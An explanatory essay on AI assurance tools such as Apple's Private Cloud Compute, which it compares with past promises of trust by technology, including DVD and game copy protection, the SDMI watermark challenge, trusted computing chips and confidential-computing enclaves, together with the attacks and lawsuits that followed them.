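# What past promises of trust by technology predict for AI assurance tools

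## What it means to replace trust with technology

AI assurance tools give outsiders evidence that a claim about an AI system is true, such as that nobody reads what customers type, or that a model passed the safety test its developer describes. Customers and governments have mostly had to take the developer's word for such claims. This is institutional trust, which means relying on a bank, court, company or auditor to act properly because law and reputation give it reason to. The tools replace that word with a technical mechanism, such as a report signed by a chip or a mathematical proof. Companies have sold mechanisms for similar purposes since the 1990s, to stop the copying of films and music, to vouch for websites, and to handle money and contracts without banks or judges. These mechanisms have now been in use long enough to compare their results with what the sellers promised.

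Private AI services make a promise of this kind. Ordinary chatbot models compute on readable text. Encryption has long protected data in storage and in transit, but that protection ends when the model starts to process a prompt, as Kerner explained in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026). Apple announced a remedy in 2024. Its *Private Cloud Compute* described servers on which a user's data "isn't accessible to anyone other than the user — not even to Apple". The Canadian company Cohere made a similar offer to businesses in September 2026, and OpenAI began testing one with a few customers that November, as Faisal reported in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026).

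Even if the hardware does everything Apple describes, the user still relies on quite a few people. Apple designs the chip, writes the operating system and signs every program the server may run. Several Apple teams inspect each server before it goes into service, and an outside observer monitors them. Another firm runs the relay that hides the user's internet address. Outside researchers have to read the software Apple publishes and report what they find. In 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of the work would run in Google's data centres, on Nvidia and Intel chips, which added those companies to the list. The user no longer depends on the restraint of every administrator with a password, which is a real gain, but still depends on designers, inspectors and suppliers, most of them companies.

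### Trust and confidence

Luhmann's *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000) gives sociologists terms for this change by separating confidence from trust, which people run together in everyday speech. People are confident when they don't consider an alternative, as when they take a Sunday walk without weighing the chance that a car will leave the road and hit them. They trust when they choose a course knowing that someone else may make them regret it. Luhmann's examples are buying a used car and leaving a babysitter alone in the flat. When things go wrong, people who were confident blame outside events, while people who trusted have to reckon with having made a bad choice.

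De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2020), in *Blockchain as a confidence machine*, applied the distinction between trust and confidence to blockchains, the shared ledgers behind Bitcoin and similar currencies, which their supporters call "trustless". They argue that confidence comes from predictability, because someone who understands a system, or has long experience of it, can form expectations without counting on anyone's goodwill. They add in a footnote that if a trustee's actions were perfectly predictable, nobody would need to trust the trustee. Bitcoin comes close to this in one respect, since anyone who can read its rules knows how many new coins the network will issue and roughly how often. They call blockchain a "confidence machine" because of this predictability. But that confidence depends on the miners who process transactions, the programmers who maintain the code and the exchanges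 where people buy coins. Any of these can behave badly, so users have to trust them instead.

De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers give two everyday examples in their follow-up, *How to Govern the Confidence Machine?* (2025). A customer at a cash machine relies on the banking system, not on any particular banker. A client who hires a lawyer relies on both the rules of the profession and the lawyer's own commitment.

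*Trust in blockchain-based systems*, a glossary entry in *Internet Policy Review*, describes one group of scholars who hold that blockchains let people coordinate without trusting each other, and another who find that these systems still depend on trust at many levels. The two groups are partly talking about trust in different people. Two strangers who trade bitcoins may not need to trust each other, but they still depend on the network's maintainers to behave properly.

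Luhmann's distinction concerns what a person perceives, so someone can be fully confident in a security product that deserves no confidence. De Filippi and colleagues' emphasis on knowing how a system works is more useful to a buyer, though few buyers have that knowledge. They rely on experts, as airline passengers do. But passengers can also rely on decades of safe flights and on safety regulation, whereas private AI services like Apple's date only from 2024.

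Luhmann also denied that confidence and trust are a zero-sum game in which more of one means less need for the other. A patient who would never have typed a diagnosis into a chatbot may do so once the provider advertises protected hardware. That patient now has more confidence in the system and also more to lose.

### Hashes, signatures, attestations and threat models

Four technical terms recur in promises of this kind.

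- A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change. Alter one comma in a long contract and its hash comes out completely different.
- A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A phone checks the maker's signature before it installs an update.
- An attestation is a report, signed by hardware, stating which software the machine has loaded. A server's chip signs the hash of its operating system, and a customer's phone compares that hash with a published list.
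- A threat model is the stated list of attackers and attacks that the designers mean a system to withstand. A bicycle lock might come with a promise against bolt cutters and none against power tools.

Apple's design combines them in sequence. Apple publishes hashes of all the code its servers run, which it calls measurements, in a public log that lets outsiders detect later deletions. Each server runs only code that Apple has signed. A phone sends a prompt only if the server's attestation matches an entry in the log, and it encrypts the prompt so that only servers that pass this check can decrypt it.

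None of these steps shows that the software is good, because a program with a serious flaw can have a hash and a valid signature like any other. Attestation also covers only what the designers chose to measure. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI feature before launch and reported in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that every unmeasured input can become a vulnerability.

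Apple acknowledges in its threat model that a skilled attacker with physical access to a server may be able to defeat some of the hardware's protections and extract data during processing. It argues that a large attack would cost too much and would probably be discovered, and that a small one could not target a chosen victim.

### Four questions for any such promise

Four questions help to separate what a tool does from what its seller would like the buyer to conclude.

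1. What exact statement does the tool establish?
2. Who holds the machine and the keys?
3. Who can make exceptions?
4. Who loses if the statement is false, and can they act on it?

The exact claim is nearly always narrower than the advertised one. An attestation shows that a certain chip loaded software with a certain hash. "Nobody can read your prompt" follows only if the chip is sound and the software keeps prompts secret, which somebody has to check by reading the software. Cohere, for instance, plans to publish its service's code so that independent auditors can check that it does not log or leak data. Whether a promise can hold also depends on the intended use. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) noted that Apple's promise to retain nothing can hold if the servers only answer requests. It could not hold if Apple also trained models on the data, because a trained model keeps traces of that data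 in its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

A machine's operator, who physically holds and runs it, has the time, tools and privacy to tamper with it. When Apple moved work into Google's buildings, it began keeping a ledger of the hardware it uses there, built so that entries can be added but not secretly changed. For components that could leak user data, it also required attestations that rest on at least two independent chip vendors, so that one dishonest or broken vendor would not be enough to expose the data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a storage option in which customers control the encryption keys and OpenAI's staff have no copy. The start-up Belfort goes furthest. Its model computes on data that stays encrypted throughout, and only the user has the key to the answer, so for secrecy it hardly matters who owns the server.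 This method limits the model's speed and size. *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* (De Poorter, 2026) gives a rate of two tokens (word fragments) per second for a small model.

Exceptions tend to be in the footnotes. OpenAI tells eligible customers on its page that it does not retain their prompts, but adds in a note at the bottom that it will still keep images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report such material. Few people would object to that exception, but it means some content can reach a human reader, and legislators can widen it. De Filippi and colleagues found that on blockchains, too, a few influential people make the decisions in emergencies that the written rules did not foresee.

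Apple has tried to close this route by leaving out the remote-access tools that administrators normally use in an outage. But it still approves all the software, so it could make an exception through a new release. That release would have to appear in the log, where researchers could see that something had changed. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after that to publish the software.

The question of who loses is easy to overlook because it is not technical. In an essay in The Hedgehog Review (2001), the sociologist Adam Seligman described a woman who can be confident in the plumber she hires because he knows she can impose formal and informal sanctions. She would need trust to leave her baby with him. The user of a private AI service is often worse placed than the plumber's customer, who can at least see the leak, because a copied prompt leaves no mark that its author could notice. A bank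 with a contract and a legal department may eventually find out and sue, but a teenager who confided in a chatbot probably will not.

### When cheating pays

The last three questions feed into a simple condition. Let G be what a cheat gains by making the statement false, C the cost of defeating the tool, p the chance of being caught and L the loss that follows. Cheating pays when

G > C + pL

The condition assumes that a cheat considers only money and keeps the gain even if caught. If a court would take the gain back, L includes that amount.

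Suppose a provider could read one business customer's prompts and sell them to a competitor. In this invented example, the sale brings in $200,000 and defeating the protected hardware costs $150,000. The provider has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, which would cost it $2 million in damages and lost business, so its expected loss, pL, is $100,000.

| Situation (invented figures) | Cost of defeating the tool, per customer | Expected penalty, per customer | Total | Does a $200,000 gain exceed it? |
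|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool, but courts and customers can punish | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Tool, but nobody can punish | $150,000 | $0 | $150,000 | Yes |
| Tool and punishment together | $150,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 | No |
| The same, with one break reused on ten customers | $15,000 | $100,000 | $115,000 | Yes |

With these numbers, neither the tool nor the threat of punishment is enough to deter the provider, but the two together are. Technology mostly supplies C, and sometimes raises p by leaving evidence. L comes almost entirely from institutions, such as courts that award damages, regulators that impose fines, and customers who are free to leave. To replace institutions, a tool would have to make C larger than G by itself. That is possible where G is small or the mathematics is very strong, but it is hard to do with a chip that sits in the cheating provider's own building.

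The arrangement in the table's last row fails if the same method can be reused. If the method works on n customers, the cost per customer is C/n, and the condition becomes G > C/n + pL. Here two customers are enough to meet it, since $75,000 plus $100,000 is less than $200,000.

A provider that steals repeatedly is more likely to be caught. If each of ten thefts carries an independent 5 per cent risk of detection, the chance that at least one is detected is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. But if the provider pays the $2 million penalty only once, however many customers it robbed, the expected penalty is about $800,000. Adding the $150,000 for the break brings the expected cost of the scheme to about $950,000, against a gain of $2 million. The single penalty would have to exceed roughly $4.6 million to make the scheme unprofitable.

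These terms help explain several features of Apple's design. Its phones encrypt each request for only a subset of the servers, and the equipment that assigns those servers cannot identify the sender. An attacker who compromises one server therefore gets a small share of requests, from users the attacker did not choose, which lowers G for anyone targeting a particular person. Reaching that person would require attacking many servers, which raises both C and p.

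The values also depend on who is cheating. An established company has a business to lose, so its L is large. A dishonest employee has less at stake, and a foreign intelligence service that no court can reach has very little. A tool may therefore deter the company that sells it but barely deter the intelligence service.

Many failures happen without anyone cheating. Apple's examples of what goes wrong in ordinary cloud services include criminals who steal administrators' passwords, but also several accidents, such as an update that starts recording sensitive data or network equipment that logs thousands of requests while engineers look for a fault. No one gains from the accidents, so the condition does not apply to them, and a mechanism that prevents them is useful even if a determined operator could defeat it. The mechanism does have to be switched on, however. *How to hunt for Backdoors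 in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a breached server that one private AI provider was running in a developer's bypass mode.

Once the finder of a break publishes it, later attackers can download the method instead of working it out in a laboratory. C then drops towards zero for everyone with the same kind of machine, and only pL still deters them. A manufacturer can raise C again by repairing the flaw with an update, or by having customers' devices reject attestations from the affected chips. If the flaw is in the silicon of machines already sold, rejecting attestations may be the only option, and that also cuts off the honest owners.

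## Copy protection for music, film and games, 1996 to now

Since the 1990s, people have published ways to break the copy protection that film studios and record companies use. This protection, called digital rights management (DRM), limits what a buyer can do with a copy of a film, song, book or game. The seller encrypts the file, and a player or program decrypts it only on the seller's terms, which might allow a single viewing or playback on three named computers.

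Copy protection is difficult because the customer needs the key to watch the film. Two people who encrypt their messages want to keep a third person out, but the customer who buys an encrypted film is both its intended viewer and the person who might copy it. The seller has to deliver the key with the film and hide it somewhere in the player, which the customer can examine at home for months. Even if the key stays perfectly hidden, other equipment can record the film when it reaches the screen and loudspeakers.

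### DVD scrambling

The studios' system for DVDs, the Content Scramble System, arrived with the first players in 1996. It encrypted the film with a title key, and the title key with a disc key. Each disc carried about 400 copies of the disc key, each encrypted with a different player key. Manufacturers who signed a licence received player keys to build into their machines. A player used its key to decrypt one copy of the disc key, then used the disc key to decrypt the title key, and the title key to decrypt the film.

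The designers had planned for leaks. If one manufacturer's key leaked, the studios could leave the matching copy off new discs, and players that used that key could not play those discs. Honest owners would have to replace or update their players.

In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only online released DeCSS, a small program that unscrambled DVDs. They had a player key that the company Xing had failed to conceal in its software. The studios could have withdrawn that key, but the scrambling was weak and the keys were short. Within weeks programmers had shown that a home computer could work out other keys without a leak. To shut out the new tools, the studios would have had to withdraw every player key, which would have stopped all DVD players already sold from playing new films.

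Biddle, England and colleagues at Microsoft noted in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002) that the DeCSS code had spread to websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, and that DVDs had sold far better than the industry expected. Sales kept growing for several years after DeCSS appeared. Most homes still had slow connections, and anyone could rent a film for a few dollars, so breaking the copy protection did the studios little immediate harm.

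### Section 1201

The United States had outlawed programs like DeCSS before Johansen released it. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work and distributing tools for doing so. Someone can therefore break this law without infringing any copyright, for instance by publishing a program that other people use to watch discs they have paid for.

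Film studios used the section against *2600*, a hacker magazine that had posted DeCSS on its website. In 2000, a federal court in New York ordered the magazine to remove the program, and an appeals court upheld the order a year later. Norway had no equivalent law at the time, and its courts acquitted Johansen in 2003.

Copy protection appealed to sellers partly because they would not have to sue copiers. Section 1201 brought the courts back in by letting sellers sue over circumvention of the lock itself. In terms of the incentive condition, DeCSS had made defeating the lock almost effortless, and the statute raised the expected penalty. The penalty rose mainly for those who were easy to identify, such as magazine publishers and electronics companies, and remained low for people who downloaded DeCSS at home.

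### The SDMI challenge

The music industry wanted something similar for songs. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of record and technology companies, planned to put watermarks in recordings. These were faint signals, meant to be inaudible, that would make a player reject a copy. In September 2000 SDMI invited the public to try to remove four candidate watermarks and defeat two other technologies.

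The contest lasted about three weeks. Challengers sent in altered recordings, and SDMI's system reported whether it could still find the mark. *Reading Between the Lines*, by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, says the team had no documentation of how the technologies worked. Another paper from the same group, *Analysis of attacks on SDMI audio watermarks* by Wu, Craver and colleagues (2001), reports successful attacks on all four watermarks.

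SDMI's director, Leonardo Chiariglione, gave a different account that November, announcing that at least three technologies had survived (BetaNews, *SDMI Says At Least Three Technologies Survived Hacker Test*, 2000). One supplier, Verance, had already said that its technology was among them. Earlier news reports had quoted unnamed people inside SDMI who said that all the technologies had been broken. The two sides may have counted differently, because an attack that removes the mark but spoils the music is of no use to a pirate. Either way, the technologies faced a much easier test than they would have after release, when attackers could have bought a player and taken its detector apart instead of spending three weeks guessing at a hidden one.

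The researchers planned to present their paper at a workshop in late April 2001. On 9 April a lawyer for the Recording Industry Association of America wrote to one of them, the Princeton professor Edward Felten, warning that publication could expose the team to action under the DMCA (letter forwarded to a mailing list by Stalder, 2001). They withdrew the paper. The association later said it had never intended to sue. The team asked a court to confirm their right to publish, and presented the work that August. The court dismissed their case in November because nobody was threatening them any longer.

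A law meant to stop piracy had thus delayed security researchers, whom buyers of any security product depend on to learn whether it works. The Librarian of Congress, who can grant exemptions from section 1201 every three years, has since granted one for good-faith security research. SDMI never chose a watermark for its second generation of players. Its members failed to agree in May 2001, and the project lapsed.

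Biddle and colleagues thought watermarking schemes would fail even if a law required them. A player that enforces watermarks does less for its owner than one that ignores them, so few people would choose it. Most designs also put the same secret key in every detector, so anyone who extracts it can share it with everyone else. The industry would then have to ask households to replace equipment they expected to keep for years.

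### Sony BMG's hidden software

Record companies cannot encrypt the music on an ordinary CD, because it has to play in machines from the 1980s, which cannot decrypt anything. Sony BMG instead tried to stop copying on computers. In 2005 it sold discs with one of two protection systems, XCP or MediaMax, which installed software on Windows computers that interfered with copying.

In October 2005 Mark Russinovich, an expert on Windows, ran a routine security scan on his computer and found what looked like a rootkit, which is malicious software that hides an intrusion. *Digital Rights Management, Spyware, and Security*, by Felten and Halderman, recounts how he traced it to a Sony BMG disc. The disc's copy protection software, XCP, hid its own files by hiding every file whose name began with certain characters, and virus writers soon gave their files such names. MediaMax, another copy protection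 program on Sony BMG discs, put software on the computer even if the buyer refused the licence agreement.

Halderman and Felten, in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* (2006), found many flaws in both of the copy protection systems used on Sony BMG's CDs. Some weakened the copy protection, and others put customers' security and privacy at risk. Sony BMG faced class actions and recalled millions of discs. Customers had no reason to want software that only restricted them, so its makers had a motive to install it quietly and make it hard to remove. Spyware makers have the same motive and use the same methods.

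The rootkit harmed paying customers but not people who downloaded the same album illegally, because their copies didn't contain it. The protection also did nothing on a computer that never ran the disc's program, so one person with such a computer could make unprotected copies for everyone else.

### The darknet argument

Biddle and colleagues had explained three years earlier why that single owner matters. They used "darknet" to mean every channel through which people share copied content, including discs passed between friends. (The word now usually refers to hidden websites.) Their argument rests on three assumptions.

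1. Some fraction of users will get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy a work if it is possible and interesting to do so.
3. Fast connections link the users to each other.

The first assumption can hold even when the locks are very good, because it requires only that somebody, perhaps an expert, gets past the lock, or that a copy leaks before the seller applies it. Under the second and third assumptions, that copy then reaches everyone who wants it. The recipients don't need to break a lock, because their copy doesn't have one.

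The paper calls a copy-protection system weak against "break once, break everywhere" if what someone learns from breaking one player works on all the others. Its main example is DVD scrambling. A stronger system, in which each player had to be broken separately, would slow the supply of new titles to the darknet but would not help with titles already there.

Researchers at Microsoft, which was developing DRM at the time, argued that DRM could still be useful, depending on the network through which people shared copies. Even sophisticated protection would achieve nothing if a copy could instantly reach everyone who wanted it. But if people could share only within small, isolated groups, even poor protection would be highly effective, since each group would need its own expert to break it. The researchers noted that legal action had worked best against the search indexes that connect such groups.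 For example, court orders over Napster's central index had effectively closed the file-sharing service. They expected legal action to keep working against such indexes, while friends continued to share copies out of sight.

The paper limits its claim to goods sold to thousands or millions of nearly anonymous buyers, and excludes military, industrial and personal secrets. A prompt typed into a private AI service is a personal secret. Nobody else has a copy to leak, so the paper's first assumption does not apply. But the processor that protects the prompt is mass-produced, so "break once, break everywhere" can still apply to it.

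### The argument in the age of streaming

The first assumption also holds for streaming. A subscriber's television or phone still has to decrypt the film, and pirate sites carry most popular releases soon after they appear. Film services respond by reserving their best picture quality for devices that keep the decrypted film inside protected hardware, a limited version of the trusted computing that DRM's designers had long hoped for. This makes the best copies harder to get, but one successful copy is still enough to supply the pirate sites.

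Connections are now far faster than in 2002, so the third assumption is stronger too. But the paper did not discuss at length how faster connections would help legal sellers. A legal service that can deliver any song in a second removes most of the reason to look for a pirated copy.

The second assumption, that people will copy when it is possible and interesting to do so, has weakened. Copying is still possible, but it no longer interests many people when a subscription costs little and works on every device they own. "The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" had recommended that sellers compete with the darknet through convenience and low prices, because tighter restrictions only make the paid version worse than the free one. The effect can also reverse, since a viewer who needs four subscriptions to follow four series has more reason to copy than one who needs a single subscription.

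Streaming is still vulnerable to "break once, break everywhere", because a leaked film can be copied worldwide and no later repair can recall it. The copy protection itself is easier to repair than a DVD player's was, because the service's own servers decide which devices receive keys. If attackers break one model of phone, the service can refuse it high-quality video the next day, though its honest owners lose out, as owners of Xing's player would have. The streaming company also checks who is paying on its own servers, and a leaked film doesn't give anyone an account.

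### What DRM does to revenue

EMI dropped DRM from its downloads in 2007, and the other large labels followed over the next two years. The different dates created something close to an experiment. The economist Laurina Zhang used them to compare albums with and without restrictions, and found that digital sales rose once the restrictions were gone. Lower-selling albums gained, but the best-sellers did not. The result fits the advice in the darknet paper. A simple explanation is that the same music was already on sale on CD without copy protection, so DRM on downloads inconvenienced buyers without keeping any music off the darknet.

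The best evidence that copy protection can work comes from games. Many publishers protect new PC games with Denuvo, an Austrian product that adds checks to a game's program to stop people from altering it. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 Denuvo games released on the Steam store between 2014 and 2022. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, he found that a crack in the first week cost a game about 20 per cent of its revenue, and a crack after six weeks about 5 per cent. heise's *Games* adds that after twelve weeks a crack made practically no difference, because most games earn little by then. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove the protection at that point and might even win over customers who dislike copy protection.

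A hypothetical game would earn $50 million if nobody cracked it. On these estimates, a crack in the first week would cost the publisher $10 million, and one after six weeks would cost $2.5 million. Copy protection that is certain to fail in the second month is therefore worth up to $7.5 million more than protection that fails immediately.

The estimates are uncertain because Steam does not publish sales, so Volckmann inferred them from user reviews and player counts. Press reports differ on the average loss. Slashdot gives 19 per cent, while heise gives a mean of 15 and a median of 20 over the first twelve weeks. Heise reports that crackers did not break expensive or well-reviewed games any faster than others, which makes it less likely that a preference for popular games distorted the comparison. A larger limitation is that every game in the sample had Denuvo, so the study can estimate what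 a publisher loses when Denuvo is cracked, but not how many customers did not buy a game because of it.

The results for music and games are compatible. A new game has no unlocked edition and earns a large share of its income within a few weeks of release. Even a short delay in piracy therefore protects substantial income, whereas an album that has been on CD for ten years gains nothing from it.

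### Games and films in 2026

The time it takes to crack Denuvo has always varied. Schneier's *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release* (2017) recorded one of its early failures, while other games went uncracked for months. At the end of 2025 pirates found a more general method. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) describes a driver, installed deep in the operating system, that intercepts Denuvo's checks and returns the expected answers. Some versions use a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system and controls how the hardware appears to it.

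TechSpot reported that pirates bypassed two of the year's major games, *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Crimson Desert*, within hours. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* reported that by spring, crackers were claiming to have bypassed every Denuvo game except those for virtual reality. Denuvo's owner, Irdeto, said it was preparing stronger versions that would not slow the games down.

To use the bypass, people have to switch off security features of Windows and give a stranger's software control of the whole computer. For those who would rather not, an anonymous cracker called voices38 makes cracks of the older kind, which remove the checks from each game. In September 2026 Denuvo sued voices38 in a California federal court over 26 games. Van der Sar explains in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker ‘voices38’ for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that Denuvo could not have sued for infringement because it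 owns none of the copyrights. The DMCA, however, lets anyone harmed by a circumvention sue, including the company that made the copy protection.

Results so far are mixed. The group behind the hypervisor bypasses reportedly broke up two weeks later, and TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) notes that a member cited legal action as a concern. If that concern led to the breakup, a lawsuit against someone else stopped the group after Denuvo's engineers had failed to. But voices38, the defendant, announced that work would continue as normal and released more cracks.

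Denuvo does not yet know whom it is suing. It first made 46 requests for data from Discord, Reddit and Valve, which runs Steam. *Denuvo gegen Voices38* (Frank, 2026) reports that the judge objected to the intrusion on privacy and that Denuvo cut the list to nine. It dropped its request for payment records, although anyone who cracks a game usually has to buy it first. The court approved the shorter list on 16 October. Van der Sar's *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker ‘voices38’, Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* reports that the answers had not identified anyone by late November. Denuvo said that one of the Steam accounts had disappeared on the day the court approved the list, and asked for 90 more days.

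The large streaming services still encrypt their films, mostly with systems from Google, Microsoft and Apple. Pirates still copy the films, but the services now tolerate the copying because most of their customers keep paying.

### Control over device makers

The studios continue to insist on encryption partly because it gives them some control over the companies that make players. A manufacturer had to sign a licence to get the keys it needed to make a DVD player. The licence required players to limit copying and to enforce region codes, which stop a disc bought in one part of the world from playing in another. Film buyers had never agreed to these rules, and manufacturers might well have ignored them if they could have built players without a licence.

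This control extended to the copies people made of their own DVDs. In 2008 RealNetworks released RealDVD, a program that let people save their DVDs to a hard disk. The copies stayed encrypted and worked on only a few computers, so the program was of little use to pirates, who had far better free tools, including DeCSS, which had been circulating since 1999. The studios still sued, and in 2009 a federal judge in California barred the sale of RealDVD, finding that it probably breached both the DVD licence and the DMCA.

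Streaming contracts work similarly. Studios require approved DRM when they license their films, so a company that wants its television or browser to show them has to support one of the approved systems. The companies that supply those systems gain influence over both the studios and the makers of televisions and browsers.

The record labels had already learned that this influence can go to someone other than the copyright owner. They had insisted that Apple put DRM on the songs it sold through iTunes. Apple controlled the keys and did not share them with other makers of players, so a customer with a few hundred purchased songs had good reason to keep buying iPods. That made Apple hard to bargain with over prices. In 2007 and 2008, the labels wanted a strong competitor to iTunes, so they let Amazon sell their music without DRM, in a format that also played on iPods.

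## Trusted computing, from the PC to the data centre, 1999 to 2026

Copy protection on PCs kept failing because the owner of a PC could inspect or alter any program that ran on it. In 1999 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed an alliance to design a security chip that could keep secrets from programs and report which software the computer had started. The chip is now called the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and almost every new Windows PC has one. Chipmakers later built the same idea into the processors of rented servers, and several private AI services now depend on it.

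### How the chip records, seals and reports

A PC starts by running a chain of programs. Firmware on the motherboard loads a small boot loader, and the boot loader loads the operating system. Each program computes the hash of the next one and sends it to the chip before letting it run. The chip joins this hash to the value already in one of its registers and hashes the two together:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

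Here m is the hash of the next program, ‖ joins two values end to end, and H is the hash function. The registers that record start-up start at a fixed value when the power comes on, and software can change them only in this way until the next restart.

Suppose malware has replaced the boot loader. The firmware sends the malware's hash to the chip before running it, so the evidence is in the register before the malware can interfere. Once running, the malware can send the chip further values, but if the hash function is sound, it cannot in practice find one that brings the register to the expected result. The chip therefore keeps a record that the malware cannot rewrite, though it does not stop the malware from running. The record is reliable only if the first piece of firmware is trustworthy, because nothing runs earlier that could measure it.

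The chip can also lock a secret to a set of register values, which engineers call sealing. The most common use is disk encryption. Windows gives the chip the disk's encryption key, and the chip returns it only if the registers hold the same values as when Windows sealed it. A thief who starts a stolen laptop from a USB stick produces different values and does not get the key. A firmware update can also change these values and lock out the owner, so Windows creates a 48-digit recovery key. Many people leave a copy of that key in their Microsoft account, and a court can order Microsoft to hand it over.

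Finally, the chip can report its registers to someone elsewhere. This is remote attestation, and it takes four steps.

1. The remote party sends a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number and its register values with a key that never leaves the chip.
3. The remote party checks the signature, and also a certificate showing that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. It compares the register values with those of software it is willing to accept.

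The random number stops an infected machine from sending a report it made before the infection. On PCs, the last two steps were the difficult ones. Safford (2002) noted in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA/Palladium/DRM* that IBM had never recorded the keys it would need to certify its chips, because no customer had asked it to. PCs also have so many combinations of firmware, drivers and updates that nobody managed to keep a list of all the acceptable values. Sealing doesn't need such a list, because the PC only has to match its own earlier state.

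### The dispute over who would be in control

Safford worked at IBM Research and was answering the chip's critics, including Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge. Anderson (2003) argued in *‘Trusted Computing’ Frequently Asked Questions* that the technology would shift ultimate control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote the software it was running.

The platform Anderson described combined the chip with protected memory in the processor, a security kernel that Microsoft was planning for Windows under the name Palladium, and online servers run by hardware and software companies. In one of his examples, Disney could use the chip to certify which player a PC was running, then release a film only to players whose makers had accepted its conditions, such as a dollar for every viewing.

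Anderson worried more about ordinary documents. In 2003 a law firm could leave Microsoft Office by installing a rival program, retraining its staff and converting its files. He predicted that five years later the firm would hold protected documents from perhaps a thousand clients and would need signed permission from each one to switch, which would let Microsoft raise its prices. He also expected courts and governments to want to use any remote-deletion feature that the music industry obtained.

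Safford had replied to an earlier version of Anderson's text, after testing his claims on the chip in his own computer. He pointed out that the chip executes nothing and cannot block a program. The lists of approved hardware and revoked serial numbers that Anderson described were not in the specification. Owners could switch the chip off or, on IBM's model, unplug it.

Safford's main argument was that the designers wanted to protect the user's data from outside attackers such as viruses. They had not tried to make the chip resist its own owner, which is much harder. A chip that its owner can defeat is a poor tool for copy protection, which Safford also thought was "stupid".

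The two men were partly talking about different things. Safford defended only the chip and explicitly left the defence of Palladium to others, while most of what Anderson feared depended on other parts of the platform. Anderson's 2003 version describes the chip as a passive recorder, as Safford had, but presents this as a change in the design.

### What became of the PC chip

Microsoft had shelved most of Palladium by 2005. The main part to reach customers was BitLocker, the disk encryption that arrived with Windows Vista. Windows 11, released in 2021, officially requires a TPM. Most owners never notice it, and it protects their files if someone steals the laptop, much as Safford said it would.

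He was also right that the chip would not withstand an attacker with physical access to the machine. Safford had argued that monitoring the wires between the chip and the processor could not reveal a private key. That holds for keys that stay on the chip, but a sealed disk key has to leave it. In 2024 a researcher who publishes under the name stacksmashing read such a key off the wires of an older laptop in 43 seconds, using a device that cost less than $10. Many newer PCs avoid this by putting the TPM's functions inside the main processor, as Anderson had predicted. Those functions are then partly software and have bugs like other software. In August 2026 TechSpot reported that Intel researchers had found a flaw in the standard's reference code, and that the same flaw in AMD's version could let a program with high privileges read sensitive data from the firmware.

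Anderson's law firm can still change its word processor, but his wider prediction came true on other devices. Many banking apps refuse to run on an Android phone whose owner has replaced the operating system, because the phone's attestation shows the change. The online game *Valorant* will not start on Windows 11 unless the TPM is on. This is meant to prevent cheating, which Anderson had listed among the likely uses. In both cases a company decides which software is acceptable on a machine that somebody else owns. This probably works better on phones than on PCs because one company often makes both the hardware and the operating system, so the list of acceptable values is short.

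Owners also depend on the processor's maker. *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a firmware update from AMD had silently turned off memory encryption on its consumer chips, but not on the Pro versions. AMD would not explain the change.

### Servers whose operator is the suspect

A hospital that rents a server from a cloud company may want to keep patients' records secret from that company. The operator holds the machine and may be the attacker, so the chip maker has to solve the problem that Safford's colleagues had left alone. The industry's answer is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor whose contents the operator should be unable to read or alter. Using a TEE in the cloud is called confidential computing.

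Intel's first design, SGX, appeared in 2015 and protects a small part of a program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that a customer rents. One server runs many virtual machines under the operator's hypervisor. All three designs combine isolation, encryption and signing.

The processor enforces isolation by checking each attempt to use memory. AMD's version keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory. The hypervisor still assigns memory to customers, but the processor stops it from changing a page that belongs to a protected machine.

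Isolation applies only to requests that pass through the processor. The data sit on separate memory modules, which a technician could remove or tap, so the processor encrypts whatever it writes there with keys that stay inside the processor. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Lübeck, Wilke (2025) wrote that access restrictions stop attacks from other software and memory encryption stops physical ones.

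The signing keys let the hospital check all this from a distance. Each processor has its own secrets, and Intel or AMD certifies the keys that depend on them. When the hospital's virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the machine's initial contents. It then signs a report containing that hash, the processor's firmware version and a random number from the hospital. The hospital releases the patients' records only if everything in the report matches what it expects. Anyone who obtained a signing key could produce a valid report for software that had never run.

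### Foreshadow and the retreat from PCs

In 2018, Jo Van Bulck of KU Leuven and colleagues at several other universities presented Foreshadow, an attack on SGX that ran entirely in software. Processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting that work early. When the prediction is wrong, they discard the result, but traces remain in the cache, a small store of recently used data. Foreshadow used those traces to read protected memory, including the keys that Intel's software used to sign attestations.

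Intel treated this as a defect. It issued updates, replaced the keys so that customers could tell repaired machines from vulnerable ones, and changed the hardware in later processors. Such repairs do not always reach verifiers quickly. In 2022 another team found that vulnerable SGX machines were still passing as trusted months after researchers had disclosed the flaws.

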